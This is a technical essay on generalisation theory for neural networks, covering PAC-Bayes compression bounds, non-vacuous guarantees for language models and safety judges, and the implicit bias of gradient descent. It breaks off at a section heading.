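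If Q puts all its weight on one model, KL is ln(1/P(h)), as before. If Q spreads its weight evenly over k models with equal prior weights, KL falls by ln k. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) describes this saving as getting bits back. When any of k models will do, the choice among them can carry a separate message of log₂ k bits, so those bits don't count towards the model's description length.

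Flat solutions benefit from this, because Q can spread over all the harmless values of a weight. With a uniform prior between −1 and 1, a weight that can be off by 0.1 in either direction adds only ln 10 nats (3.3 bits) to KL. But a million such weights would still give a penalty of 4.8. Reducing the penalty to 0.24 would require a typical weight to be free to vary over more than 99% of its prior range.

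### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with random weights. Lotfi and colleagues recount that the pair found a solution with SGD, then minimised a PAC-Bayes bound to find a weight distribution Q that covered a large volume of low-loss solutions around it. The resulting bound on the error was 16.1% for a two-category version of MNIST.

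Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, obtained bounds for much larger networks by training and compressing them with standard methods. Their bound on ImageNet error was 96.5%, which is non-vacuous but only slightly below the 99.9% error of random guessing. They called their bounds far from tight, and said that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would have a sharp bound if it were compressed to 30 KiB, about a tenth of the size they had reached. The formula for code lengths supports this, giving a penalty of about 26 points and therefore a bound of 36%, against a test error of 30%. Zhou and colleagues also found that networks that overfitted more needed more bits.

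Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further than Zhou and colleagues had. They kept the starting weights θ₀ fixed and trained only a short list of numbers w, which set all the weights through θ = θ₀ + Aw, where A is a random matrix. A short program can regenerate A and θ₀ from a random seed, so only w needs a description. They rounded the entries of w to a few levels, which they also adjusted during training, and used a code that uses fewer bits for common levels. The file that gave their best MNIST bound was 0.38 KB, compared with 6.23 KB for Zhou and colleagues.

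The table shows their bounds on the test error, in per cent, at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Prior fixed before the data | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

With the fixed prior, the bounds also depended on structure in the data. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a multilayer perceptron, each with 500,000 parameters. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. After they shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network became much less compressible and the perceptron had the better bound. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100%.

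### Wilson's case for the old theory

Wilson argues that bounds like these already explain why overparameterised networks generalise, and that deep learning therefore does not require a new theory of generalisation. His central idea is the soft inductive bias, which means keeping a very flexible hypothesis class and adding a preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well. The usual advice for avoiding overfitting is to restrict the hypothesis class instead.

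A convolutional network, for example, has a hard restriction, because it must use the same filter weights everywhere in an image. We could make this restriction soft by training a multilayer perceptron with a penalty for departing from that pattern. Wilson describes earlier work that did something similar with rotational symmetry. On molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate, networks with a soft preference for the symmetry did as well as networks with the symmetry built in. When the data was only approximately symmetric, the networks with the soft preference did much better.

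A prior in a generalisation bound works the same way. The class can contain networks that memorise anything without loosening the bound for a network with a short description. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their random-label experiments that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which such enormous networks are simple. Wilson replies that Kolmogorov complexity is such a measure.

It is hard to settle whether bounds based on short descriptions explain the success of real networks, because the answer depends on which network a bound covers, why that network has a short description, and where the prior came from.

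### Bounds on a substitute network

The bound of 58.2% for CIFAR-10 applies to a compressed network, which may predict worse than the network an engineer would use. Zhang and Louis found that the compressed network's training error made up a large part of this kind of bound, and that this error rose towards the test error as the training sample grew. Ordinary networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so they argue that the bound reflects how good the compression is more than why the original network generalises.

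They also object that the KL term stayed almost the same as the sample grew. This seems weaker, because the penalty still falls as n grows if KL is constant. A code whose length depends mainly on how many numbers it stores will also give a roughly constant KL if that number is fixed.

Taking a majority vote partly solves the problem that these bounds apply to random networks. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the models drawn from Q are wrong, so the vote's risk is at most twice the average risk. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1% on the average risk therefore gives a bound of 32.2% for the vote, though the vote is still not the network that SGD found.

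Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, found a way to certify the original network without changing it. They first bound the risk of a simpler surrogate. If the original network is wrong about an example, then either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so

risk of the original ≤ risk of the surrogate + probability that they disagree

Fresh unlabelled examples are enough to estimate the last term, because checking whether two networks disagree requires no labels. If the networks disagree on 5% of 10,000 such examples, the term is at most 6.2% at 95% confidence. Negrea and colleagues' earlier proposal also used a surrogate but lacked this way to bound its difference from the trained network. Bazinet and colleagues tried the method on several networks, including a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2, and report much stronger guarantees than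 other computable bounds give for unmodified networks. If the fresh examples were labelled, an ordinary test on them would usually give a tighter result, so the method is mainly useful when labels are expensive.

Even a surrogate stored in a large file can have a short description if a fixed procedure can rebuild it from a few training examples. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 examples are enough. Specifying which 500 takes about 4,000 bits, and the surrogate's errors on the other 49,500 then give a bound with a penalty of about 0.17. This approach is called sample compression, and Bazinet and colleagues also use it.

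Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim to bound the error of 30 unmodified ImageNet networks using only their training data. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and calculate a penalty from the number of training images in each region. With their simplest division, the penalty is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. Adding this to one vision transformer's training error of 3.5% gives a bound of 40.1%, compared with a test error of 20.3%.

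This cannot be a valid guarantee, because the penalty does not depend on the labels. Inception V3 fitted random ImageNet labels with a training error of 4.8%, so the same formula would bound its risk at about 41%, but its test error was 99.9%. The proof appears to go wrong in a step that treats the trained network as fixed while averaging over the sample that produced it. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover a network chosen for its fit to the sample.

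### Why the description is short

If a network fits the data and has a short description, a compression bound shows that its risk is low, but the bound does not explain why training should find such a network among all those that fit. Lotfi and colleagues also do not claim the converse, that networks which generalise must be compressible.

In their experiments, gradient descent on the whole training set, without the random batches of SGD, gave almost the same bounds as SGD. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, for example, the bound was 75.3%, compared with 74.7% for SGD. The randomness of SGD is therefore not necessary for this degree of compressibility.

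The effect of network size is less clear. Wilson says that larger networks can be stored in less memory after training than smaller ones, and that recent bounds improve as networks grow. Lotfi and colleagues report the opposite as a limitation of their method. Their bounds are better for networks with fewer parameters, although larger networks tend to generalise better. They suggest that a better compression scheme might reverse this. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions, so his argument depends on separate evidence about which solutions training and architecture favour.

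### Priors that have seen the data

Wilson cites the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 as evidence that these guarantees can be surprisingly tight. He doesn't mention that Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on some of the images, centred the prior on it, and computed the bound using only the remaining images. This is valid because the prior does not depend on those remaining images. However, the final network hardly differed from the one at the centre of the prior, so the KL term was close to zero. The bound is therefore essentially Hoeffding's inequality applied to a held-out set.

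Lotfi and colleagues point this out and conclude that only a prior fixed before seeing the data can explain the whole of learning. With such a prior, their bound on the CIFAR-10 test error is 58.2%, whereas the small Inception network in the random-label study had a test error of 14.2% even without regularisation. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowers the bound to 35.1%, but this explains only what the network learned from CIFAR-10, not how it learned from ImageNet.

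Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, show how much a prior can matter when data are scarce. They left a language model's weights unchanged and searched for the best short instruction, or prompt, for detecting hate speech. Their prior was the probability a language model assigned to each prompt. Without introductory text to guide the prior, the bound on the error was 73%. With a sentence describing the task, the search found the prompt "Is this hate speech?" and the bound fell to 47%, while the test error fell only from 14.9% to 11.2%. A longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, had the lowest training error (8.7%) but a test error of 14.1% and a bound of 95%.

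These bounds hold at 90% confidence and assume 160 examples. A plain test on 160 fresh comments would have had a penalty of only 8.5 points. The comments come from a public dataset, so the language model may have seen them in training. If it did, the prior depends on the sample and the bound does not strictly hold.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that the prior plays a similar role in most PAC-Bayes bounds. For a given prior, the best bound depends only on how the prior's weight is distributed over models with different training errors. For example, suppose models with a training error of at most 5% have total prior weight p. If Q is the prior restricted to these models, then KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/p). With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, keeping the penalty to 5 percentage points requires p to be at least about 10^(−105).

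We cannot tell from the bound whether a given prior meets this condition, though it may seem easy to meet. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes needs further theory about why good predictors have enough prior weight before it can explain generalisation. This weakens Wilson's claim that the old theory is sufficient, but the bounds remain valid.

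## Guarantees for large language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative log of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The compression bounds for image classifiers do not apply here because they require independent examples and a loss with an upper limit. Tokens in a text depend on one another, and the log loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to the actual token approaches zero. Theorists have found ways around both problems and obtained non-vacuous guarantees for models with billions of parameters, though usually for a modified version of the model.

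### Putting a limit on the loss

The standard remedy for the unbounded loss is to mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model assigns probability p to a token, the smoothed model assigns it (1 − α)p + α/V. Every probability is then at least α/V, so the loss is at most ln(V/α). With a vocabulary of 50,000 and α = 0.1, this limit is 13.1 nats.

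Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, because each smoothed probability is at least 90% of the original. A smaller α would reduce this increase but raise the limit, and the penalty in the bound is proportional to the limit.

### Documents or tokens as examples

Lotfi, Finzi and others adapted their compression method to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They treated each document as one independent example, with its loss averaged over its tokens, so n in the earlier formula is the number of documents.

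This makes n small. In the earlier example of a compute-optimal model with a billion parameters, the 20 billion training tokens made up only 5 million documents. If each parameter takes 3 bits, the formula gives a penalty of 189 nats. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the penalty to 5 nats would require describing the model in about 2 million bits, or 0.002 bits per parameter.

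As with the image classifiers, the method therefore trains only a short list of numbers w. It computes the weights as θ₀ + LoRA(Pw). LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. The random matrix P maps w to the entries of these thin matrices, which far outnumber the entries of w.

The best bound for the GPT-2 architecture, on text cut into pieces of 1,024 tokens, was 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. This is equivalent to choosing among about 4,400 equally likely tokens instead of 50,000. The bound on how often the model's top prediction is wrong was 96.17%. Bounds for whole documents were similar. Finzi and colleagues say that the necessary compression, by a factor of more than 100, severely harms the model's performance.

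*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead counts every token as an example. It uses Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to dependent data. Suppose a model fixed in advance processes a text in order. At each token, the difference of interest is the expected loss given all the earlier tokens, minus the actual loss. This difference has an expected value of zero whatever came before, and it lies in an interval of length Δ, the limit on the loss. The running totals of these differences form a martingale.

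Hoeffding's proof used independence only to bound the expected value of exp(λ × the sum of the differences). For a martingale, we can bound this value by removing the tokens one at a time, starting from the end. Whatever the earlier text, the last token multiplies the expected value by at most exp(λ²Δ²/8), and the same is then true of the token before it. After D tokens the bound is exp(Dλ²Δ²/8), the same as for independent tokens. We can then divide the failure probability among the possible models as before.

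For the billion-parameter model, the penalty falls from 189 nats to 3.0, but the guarantee now covers a different quantity, the token-level risk. This is the expected loss on a next token redrawn with its context unchanged, averaged over all positions in the training text.

### A bound that counts parameters

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound for models whose weights have been quantised, or rounded to a few bits each. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and b the number of bits per parameter. With high probability, the token-level risk of the quantised and smoothed model is at most

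R̂ + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

where R̂ is the training loss of the original model and C is the length of the model's description, in nats, per training token:

C = (N/D) × b × ln 2, plus a term that is negligible for billions of tokens

Their example has a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, so C is 0.104.

| Term | What it accounts for | Nats per token |
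|---|---|---|
| C ln V | Description length, times the loss of random guessing | 1.12 |
| √(2C) | Smoothing | 0.46 |
| Quantisation gap | Rise in training loss when the weights are rounded | 0.10 |
| Σ√C | Variation in the loss, with Σ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 1.71 |

Finzi and colleagues round C up to 1/9 and get 1.8 nats. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the risk is at most about 3.8 nats, well below the 10.8 nats of random guessing.

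The largest term is proportional to C, whereas Azuma's inequality gives a penalty proportional to √C, which is larger when C is small. Azuma's inequality allows for a loss that jumps between its extremes at every token. If the loss usually stays near its expected value, its average converges faster, and a bound that uses the variance can be tighter. The true expected loss at each position is unknown, so Finzi and colleagues replace it with the average loss if the next token were drawn from the model's own predictions. Σ measures how far the actual losses are from this substitute. On the Pythia models, Σ fell towards 0.27 as model size increased, so the 0.1 in the example seems optimistic. Using 0.4 instead would add only about 0.1 nats.

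The smoothing term holds for a well-chosen α, about 9% here. Finzi and colleagues call this term pessimistic, and part of the excess comes from simplifying the formula to √(2C), which is an upper bound. With the best α, the exact value is (1 + C) ln(1 + C) − C ln C, or 0.34 nats in the example.

In this setting, the parameter count multiplied by the bits per parameter does support a guarantee. The image classifiers in the random-label experiments had at least 24 weights per training image, but a compute-optimal language model has 20 tokens per parameter, and the martingale argument lets each token count as an example. With 200 tokens per parameter and no change in Σ or the quantisation gap, the penalty would fall to about 0.37 nats.

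Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia models at 4 bits per parameter. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it failed to quantise properly. Both the bound and the training loss improved with model size. However, C ln V and the smoothing term made up most of the penalty, and neither shrinks with size if N/D and b stay the same. Only the two smaller terms fell. To show that the whole gap shrinks, we need a description whose length grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

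### Coding the training run

A file of rounded weights takes up the same space however much the model has learned. Prequential coding avoids this by describing the training run instead. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the model's predictions, using log₂(1/p) bits for a token with probability p. Both then train on that batch in the same way and use the updated model for the next one. At the end, the receiver has the text and the trained model, and the total code length is the area under the training loss curve.

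Most of this code describes the text rather than the model. A code for a million tosses of a fair coin would take at least a million bits, although there is nothing to learn. Finzi and colleagues therefore subtracted the bits needed to encode the text with the final model. The remainder grew roughly as √N, and they predict that it will fall below the size of the 4-bit weights at between 20 and 30 billion parameters. But the remainder only estimates the information in the model. No decoder can rebuild the model from that many bits, so the remainder does not give a valid guarantee.

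*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a valid code that avoids most of the bits needed to encode the text. The code describes a student model that trains on samples of its own output, chosen with the help of a teacher model. The teacher usually has the same architecture as the student and trains on real data.

Suppose, for example, that the code is used to send coin tosses, and that the student gives heads a probability of 50% while the teacher gives it 75%. A shared random number generator draws candidate tosses from the student's predictions. The sender accepts every head but only one tail in three, so 75% of the accepted tosses are heads, which matches the teacher's probability. The sender records only the position of each accepted candidate in the sequence. The receiver uses the same generator to recreate that candidate and trains an identical copy of the student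 on it, without needing the teacher.

With large batches and a more efficient rule for accepting candidates, the requential code length is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's, which is 0.19 bits per toss. Encoding tosses from the teacher with the student's predictions would take 1 bit each. Once the student also predicts 75%, the requential code length falls almost to zero, whereas a prequential code still uses 0.81 bits per toss.

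Producing the code for a language model would usually take far too long, because the sender would have to try about 2^KL candidates per batch, where KL is the divergence for the batch in bits. Qiu and colleagues instead sample directly from the teacher and calculate how long the code would have been, which is enough for a bound because the bound depends only on the code's length.

They tested the method on models with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens. The requential code took between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code, which was longer than a file of the full 32-bit weights. The requential code also seems to measure learning rather than unpredictability. Among datasets of 5 billion tokens each, it was longest for text, shorter for images and very short for random strings, while the prequential codes for all three were of similar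 length.

### Larger models with shorter descriptions

Qiu and colleagues then compared models of different sizes at the same loss. The requential code needed to reach that loss became shorter as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. Combining up to eight models into an ensemble also shortened the code, despite the extra parameters.

This supports Wilson's claim that larger networks find more compressible solutions, which the compression bounds for image classifiers had not shown. However, part of the advantage may come from the coding method, since a larger student uses more computation to encode and decode its training data. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models might compress further if larger models were used to help code their data.

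The shorter codes improve the token-level bound. Qiu and colleagues report a rate near 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal models. With 20 tokens per parameter and Σ = 0.3, this gives a penalty of about 0.7 nats, compared with 2.1 nats at 4 bits per parameter. For compute-optimal models with up to a billion or more parameters, their requential bounds were better than those from an idealised 4-bit quantisation that does not increase the loss. The requential bounds also tightened as the models grew. Except in the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power of model size. If this trend continues, the guaranteed gap will shrink towards zero, but no theorem guarantees that it will continue.

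Repeating data also affects the code's length. Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the penalty rose faster, so the bound was tightest after about one pass. A file of quantised weights would have stayed the same size throughout. The result fits the usual experience that repetition leads to overfitting, but it does not show when the test loss starts to rise. A requential code can only get longer during training, even if the model forgets some of what it learned, so some of the increase in the penalty may be unrelated to overfitting.

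The guarantee covers the student. A developer who wants to deploy the teacher would need a separate argument that the two perform similarly.

### When a model writes its own context

A token-level guarantee provides little information about how a model performs in new contexts. For example, the training text might contain correct multiplications such as "37 × 48 = 1776". The question determines the answer, so redrawing a digit of the answer in the same context always gives the same digit. A model that memorised these answers therefore has no token-level generalisation gap on them, even if it gets all other multiplications wrong. A document-level guarantee would account for these errors, because fresh documents contain fresh questions.

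When a model generates text, its own output becomes part of its context, so an early mistake can lead to contexts that never occur in the training text. A bound on the loss for human-written text, whether per token or per document, does not limit the model's errors in those contexts. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the link between token-level and full-sequence generalisation needs more study, and that bounding the quality of generated text may be more relevant.

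*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the quality of generated answers on tasks where a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code the model writes. The model trains by attempting such problems and receiving rewards for correct answers. The guarantee is a lower limit on its average reward on new problems.

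The same prompt can lead to many answers, whose probabilities depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick to separate the randomness from the model. Before each token, they add independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to every token's score, then choose the token with the highest total. This gives each token the same probability as ordinary sampling. The prompt, the noise and the weights then determine the whole answer, and neither the prompt nor the noise depends on the model.

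With m training prompts and n sampled answers per prompt, the penalty is 1 + 1/√n times the usual one for m examples. The bound needs a short description of how fine-tuning changed the base model, but it allows any method of finding that change. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with an ordinary fine-tuning method. They then trained a student to imitate it, changing only a few numbers for each weight matrix, and rounded those numbers to five levels.

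The experiments used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B and covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, with about 440,000 to 2.5 million prompts per subject. The guaranteed accuracies were 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and 6–11% below the student's. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance. Standard LoRA fine-tuning of the same base model gave vacuous bounds.

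For tasks other than database queries, the penalty for generalising to fresh prompts was 7–8 points, which allows a description of about a kilobyte. The improvement over the base model therefore cannot consist of memorised answers to hundreds of thousands of problems. A held-out test would again give a stronger guarantee than the bound, and would need only a small fraction of the prompts.

As in the hate-speech example, the bound would not strictly hold if the base model had already trained on some of the prompts, which came from public collections. It also covers only new prompts from the training distribution.

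In the database task, the model could query the database for up to five turns before giving its final answer. The theorem extends to such interactions if the environment is deterministic, or if its randomness can be separated from the model in the same way. It does not cover live online tools or environments that change between training and use.

### Counting comparisons

In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) get a short description by limiting how much information the training procedure retains from the data. At each step, an optimiser proposes a change to the model, evaluates the new version on the whole training set, and keeps only the answer to one question, such as whether the new version beat the best one so far. If each answer has two possible values, at most 2^b final models are possible after b steps, so the finite-class bound applies however many parameters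 the optimiser changed.

The experiments used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with 7,473 training examples, and allowed 100 to 150 steps. At 95% confidence, the penalty after 150 steps is about 8.5 points, which is larger than most of the improvements. Averaged over five runs of 150 steps, test accuracy rose by 0.3 points for Llama 3.1-8B and by 2.9 points for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The bound therefore limits the damage from overfitting but does not guarantee that training helped.

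One variant runs three shorter searches and keeps the best result. With 100 steps per search, it improved Llama's accuracy by 7.1 points in a single run, about the same as its penalty of 7.0. Labiad and colleagues also report gains from runs longer than their theory allows.

### Certifying a judge

Developers increasingly use one language model to judge whether another model's responses are safe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rate of such a judge and its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a response is unsafe and the correct label, 0 or 1. The judge only classifies finished responses, so both losses are at most 1 and smoothing is unnecessary.

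Lamb and colleagues fine-tune an existing safety model and describe only the change. Their most compact method stores as little as one number per layer, rounded to 2 bits. For a model with 32 layers, these numbers take 64 bits. The method uses a single 16-bit scale for the whole model, for a total of 80 bits, because a separate scale for each layer would add 512 bits.

On BeaverTails, which has about 300,000 labelled examples, the certified error rate for this method was between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the safety model. With standard LoRA, the descriptions took between 0.8 and 28 million bits and the certified error rate was 100%, which guarantees nothing. However, the compact judges' error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the standard LoRA judges.

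Lamb and colleagues conclude that the tightness of the certificate depends more on the length of the description than on the size of the safety model. This follows largely from the formula, which includes description length but not model size. Their finding that such short descriptions were enough for reasonably accurate judges is more informative.

The certificates were non-vacuous even with 792 examples. Lamb and colleagues present this as an advantage when labels are scarce, because all the data can be used for training. But at 80 bits, the square-root formula gives a penalty of 19 percentage points, while holding out a quarter of the examples for testing would give a penalty of 8.7. Their bound is tighter than this formula when the training error is low, which narrows the difference.

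The guarantee applies only to responses from one fixed generator. If the developer changes the generator's weights, system prompt or sampling method, or if users start to send different prompts, the developer needs a new certificate computed on new data. The original safety model must also be independent of the labelled sample.

### One price for identical behaviour

Quantisation can make different sets of weights behave identically, so a code that specifies one particular set uses more bits than necessary. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) adds up the prior probabilities of all implementations that have the same loss on every input. An implementation here includes the rounding of intermediate results as well as the weights. If there are only three implementations, all equally probable under the prior, and two of them behave identically,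 describing their shared behaviour takes ln(3/2) nats instead of ln 3, a saving of one bit.

For six small four-layer models, this gave bounds of 0.60 to 0.66 bits per predicted token. An ordinary compressed code gave bounds 0.01 to 0.03 bits higher. The text samples came from a finite collection chosen beforehand, so the guarantee covers only that collection.

For larger models, Eamaz and Soltanalian certify only that certain edits to a model rarely change its predictions. In OLMoE-1B-7B, they identified 27,550 weights in the output layer whose signs could be flipped in any combination with little effect on the predictions. A test on 8,192 fresh pieces of text gave an upper limit of 0.26% on the chance that any permitted combination would change a prediction on new text. This guarantee does not limit how often the unedited model is wrong.

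## How training and architecture favour some solutions

A compression bound can limit the generalisation error of a network with a short description, but it does not explain why training finds such a network when many others fit the data equally well. One possible reason is implicit regularisation, in which the training procedure favours some of these equally good fits without an explicit penalty. Another possible reason is that some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others, so almost any method of fitting the data would tend to find them.

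### The smallest exact fit

In linear regression with more weights than examples, we can prove which exact fit gradient descent reaches. Let the model predict w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, and let the loss be ½Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². Its gradient is

Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Each step subtracts a multiple of this gradient from w. If w starts at zero, it therefore remains a weighted sum of the training inputs after every step. So is the exact fit w* to which it converges when the learning rate is small enough.

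Now take any other exact fit v. Both fits give the same prediction on every training input, so (v − w*)·xᵢ = 0 for every i. The difference v − w* is at right angles to all the training inputs, and therefore also to w*. By Pythagoras's theorem,

‖v‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v − w*‖²

so w* has the smallest norm of all the exact fits.

Suppose the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 5. To fit it exactly, the weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which is true of (5, 0), (1, 2) and infinitely many other settings. Starting from zero, every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, they go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then to (0.75, 1.5). The error halves each time, and the weights converge to (1, 2), whose squared length is 5, compared with 25 for (5, 0).

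Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that momentum and random batches do not change this outcome. The starting point does change it, because training converges to the exact fit nearest to where it began, as Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. A start at (3, 0) therefore leads to (3.4, 0.8).

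The solution that gradient descent finds also depends on the units of the inputs. If we record the second input in units ten times smaller, its value becomes 20, and gradient descent from zero ends at weights equivalent to (0.01, 2.49) in the old units. For a new case with inputs 1 and 0, the prediction is then about 0.01 instead of 1.

We can also change the result by writing the same model differently. Let w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and train u₁ and u₂ with very small steps. Each parameter now grows at a rate proportional to its own size as well as to its input, so the parameter with the larger input can grow much larger than the other. If u₁ and u₂ both start at 0.01, training ends at w = (0.016, 2.492), which is nearly sparse, meaning that almost all the weight is on one input. If both start at 1, it ends at (1.35, 1.82). *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot,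 Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) analyses networks of this type in detail and shows that the starting scale, the depth and the loss function all affect which solution training reaches.

### The largest margin, reached slowly

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss or its version for several categories. For two categories, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the score multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1. If a weighted sum of the inputs classifies every training example correctly, doubling its weights lowers the loss further. No finite weights therefore minimise the loss, and the weights keep growing during training, although the predicted category depends only on their direction.

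Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction converges to the one with the largest margin, which here means the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. For almost every dataset that a linear classifier can separate, and for any small enough learning rate, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a bounded remainder

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example an m of at least 1. The reason is that each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to about exp(−m). An example with m = 10 contributes less than a hundredth as much as one with m = 5. Once the weights are large, almost the whole gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and the updates increase their distance from it.

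In a simulation by Soudry and colleagues, the examples nearest the boundary were (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in one category and the same points with reversed signs in the other. A classifier that used only the second coordinate would separate them with a margin of 0.5. Gradient descent instead moved towards the direction (1, 1), which has the largest margin, 1.41. On a stretched version of the data, Adam also separated the categories but did not converge to the largest margin.

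The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about a thousand but only halves the gap. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why long training can help even when the training loss is already tiny. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

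| Epoch | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0.0001 | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident in its wrong predictions, which sharply increases the loss. Stopping training when the validation loss was lowest would have reduced accuracy by 3.5 points. But nearly all of the improvement came before the network fitted the training data exactly, so the table is weak evidence that a widening margin improves generalisation.

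The theory is less complete for deep networks. Vardi describes results for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. In these networks, if the training loss becomes small enough, the direction of the weights converges to a point that meets the standard necessary conditions for maximising the margin. That point may not even be a local optimum. Residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, are not homogeneous, and Vardi wrote that their implicit bias was not well understood.

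Grokking is a striking example of late improvement. Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that a small transformer could fit its training examples of modular arithmetic within about a thousand steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on unseen examples. Both the early and late solutions fit the training data, so something in the training procedure must favour the one that generalises. This preference may come partly from explicit regularisation, since weight decay speeds up the change considerably.

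### Low rank, but no single norm

Matrix factorisation is the simplest model with more than one layer of weights in which this question becomes difficult. Suppose a film service wants to fill the gaps in a table of ratings. It writes the table as a product AB of two matrices and trains both by gradient descent on the known ratings. If A and B are large enough, they can fill the gaps with any values. In practice, training from small initial values tends to give a table of low rank, which is a sum of a few tables, each with rows that are all multiples of a single row.

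We can see how this happens when the whole table is known and the factors already line up with its patterns. With very small steps, a pattern of current strength s and final strength σ grows at the rate 2s(σ − s). Suppose two patterns start at 0.001 and have final strengths of 10 and 1. The stronger one reaches half its final strength at time 0.46, when the weaker one has reached only 0.0025. The weaker one reaches half its final strength at time 3.45. For most of the time in between, the learned table is almost exactly rank 1.

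Soudry and colleagues recount a conjecture by Suriya Gunasekar and others that gradient descent, started very close to zero and run with very small steps, converges to the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. This norm is the sum of the strengths of the patterns (the singular values), and minimising it often but not always gives a low rank. Suppose the first row of a two-by-two table of ratings is 1 and 2, and the second row starts with 2 and has a gap. Filling the gap with 4 gives a rank of 1 and a nuclear norm of 5, while filling it with 1 lowers the nuclear norm to 4 but raises the rank to 2.

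Later work counted against any explanation of this kind. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reports that Sanjeev Arora and others rigorously ruled out norm-based penalties as a substitute for gradient descent's implicit regularisation. Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen gave a clear counterexample in 2020. In their two-by-two table, the top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry, z, is missing.

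Every exact fit has a determinant of z × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. When training takes very small steps from a suitable small starting point, the determinant of AB never changes sign. If it starts positive, z times the bottom-right entry must stay above the product of the other two entries, which approaches 1. But the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so z must grow without limit. Every norm of the table therefore goes to infinity, even though fits with a small norm exist. Relative to its size, the table gets closer to a rank-1 table, so in this example the outcome of training can be described by rank but not by any norm.

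### Training at the edge of stability

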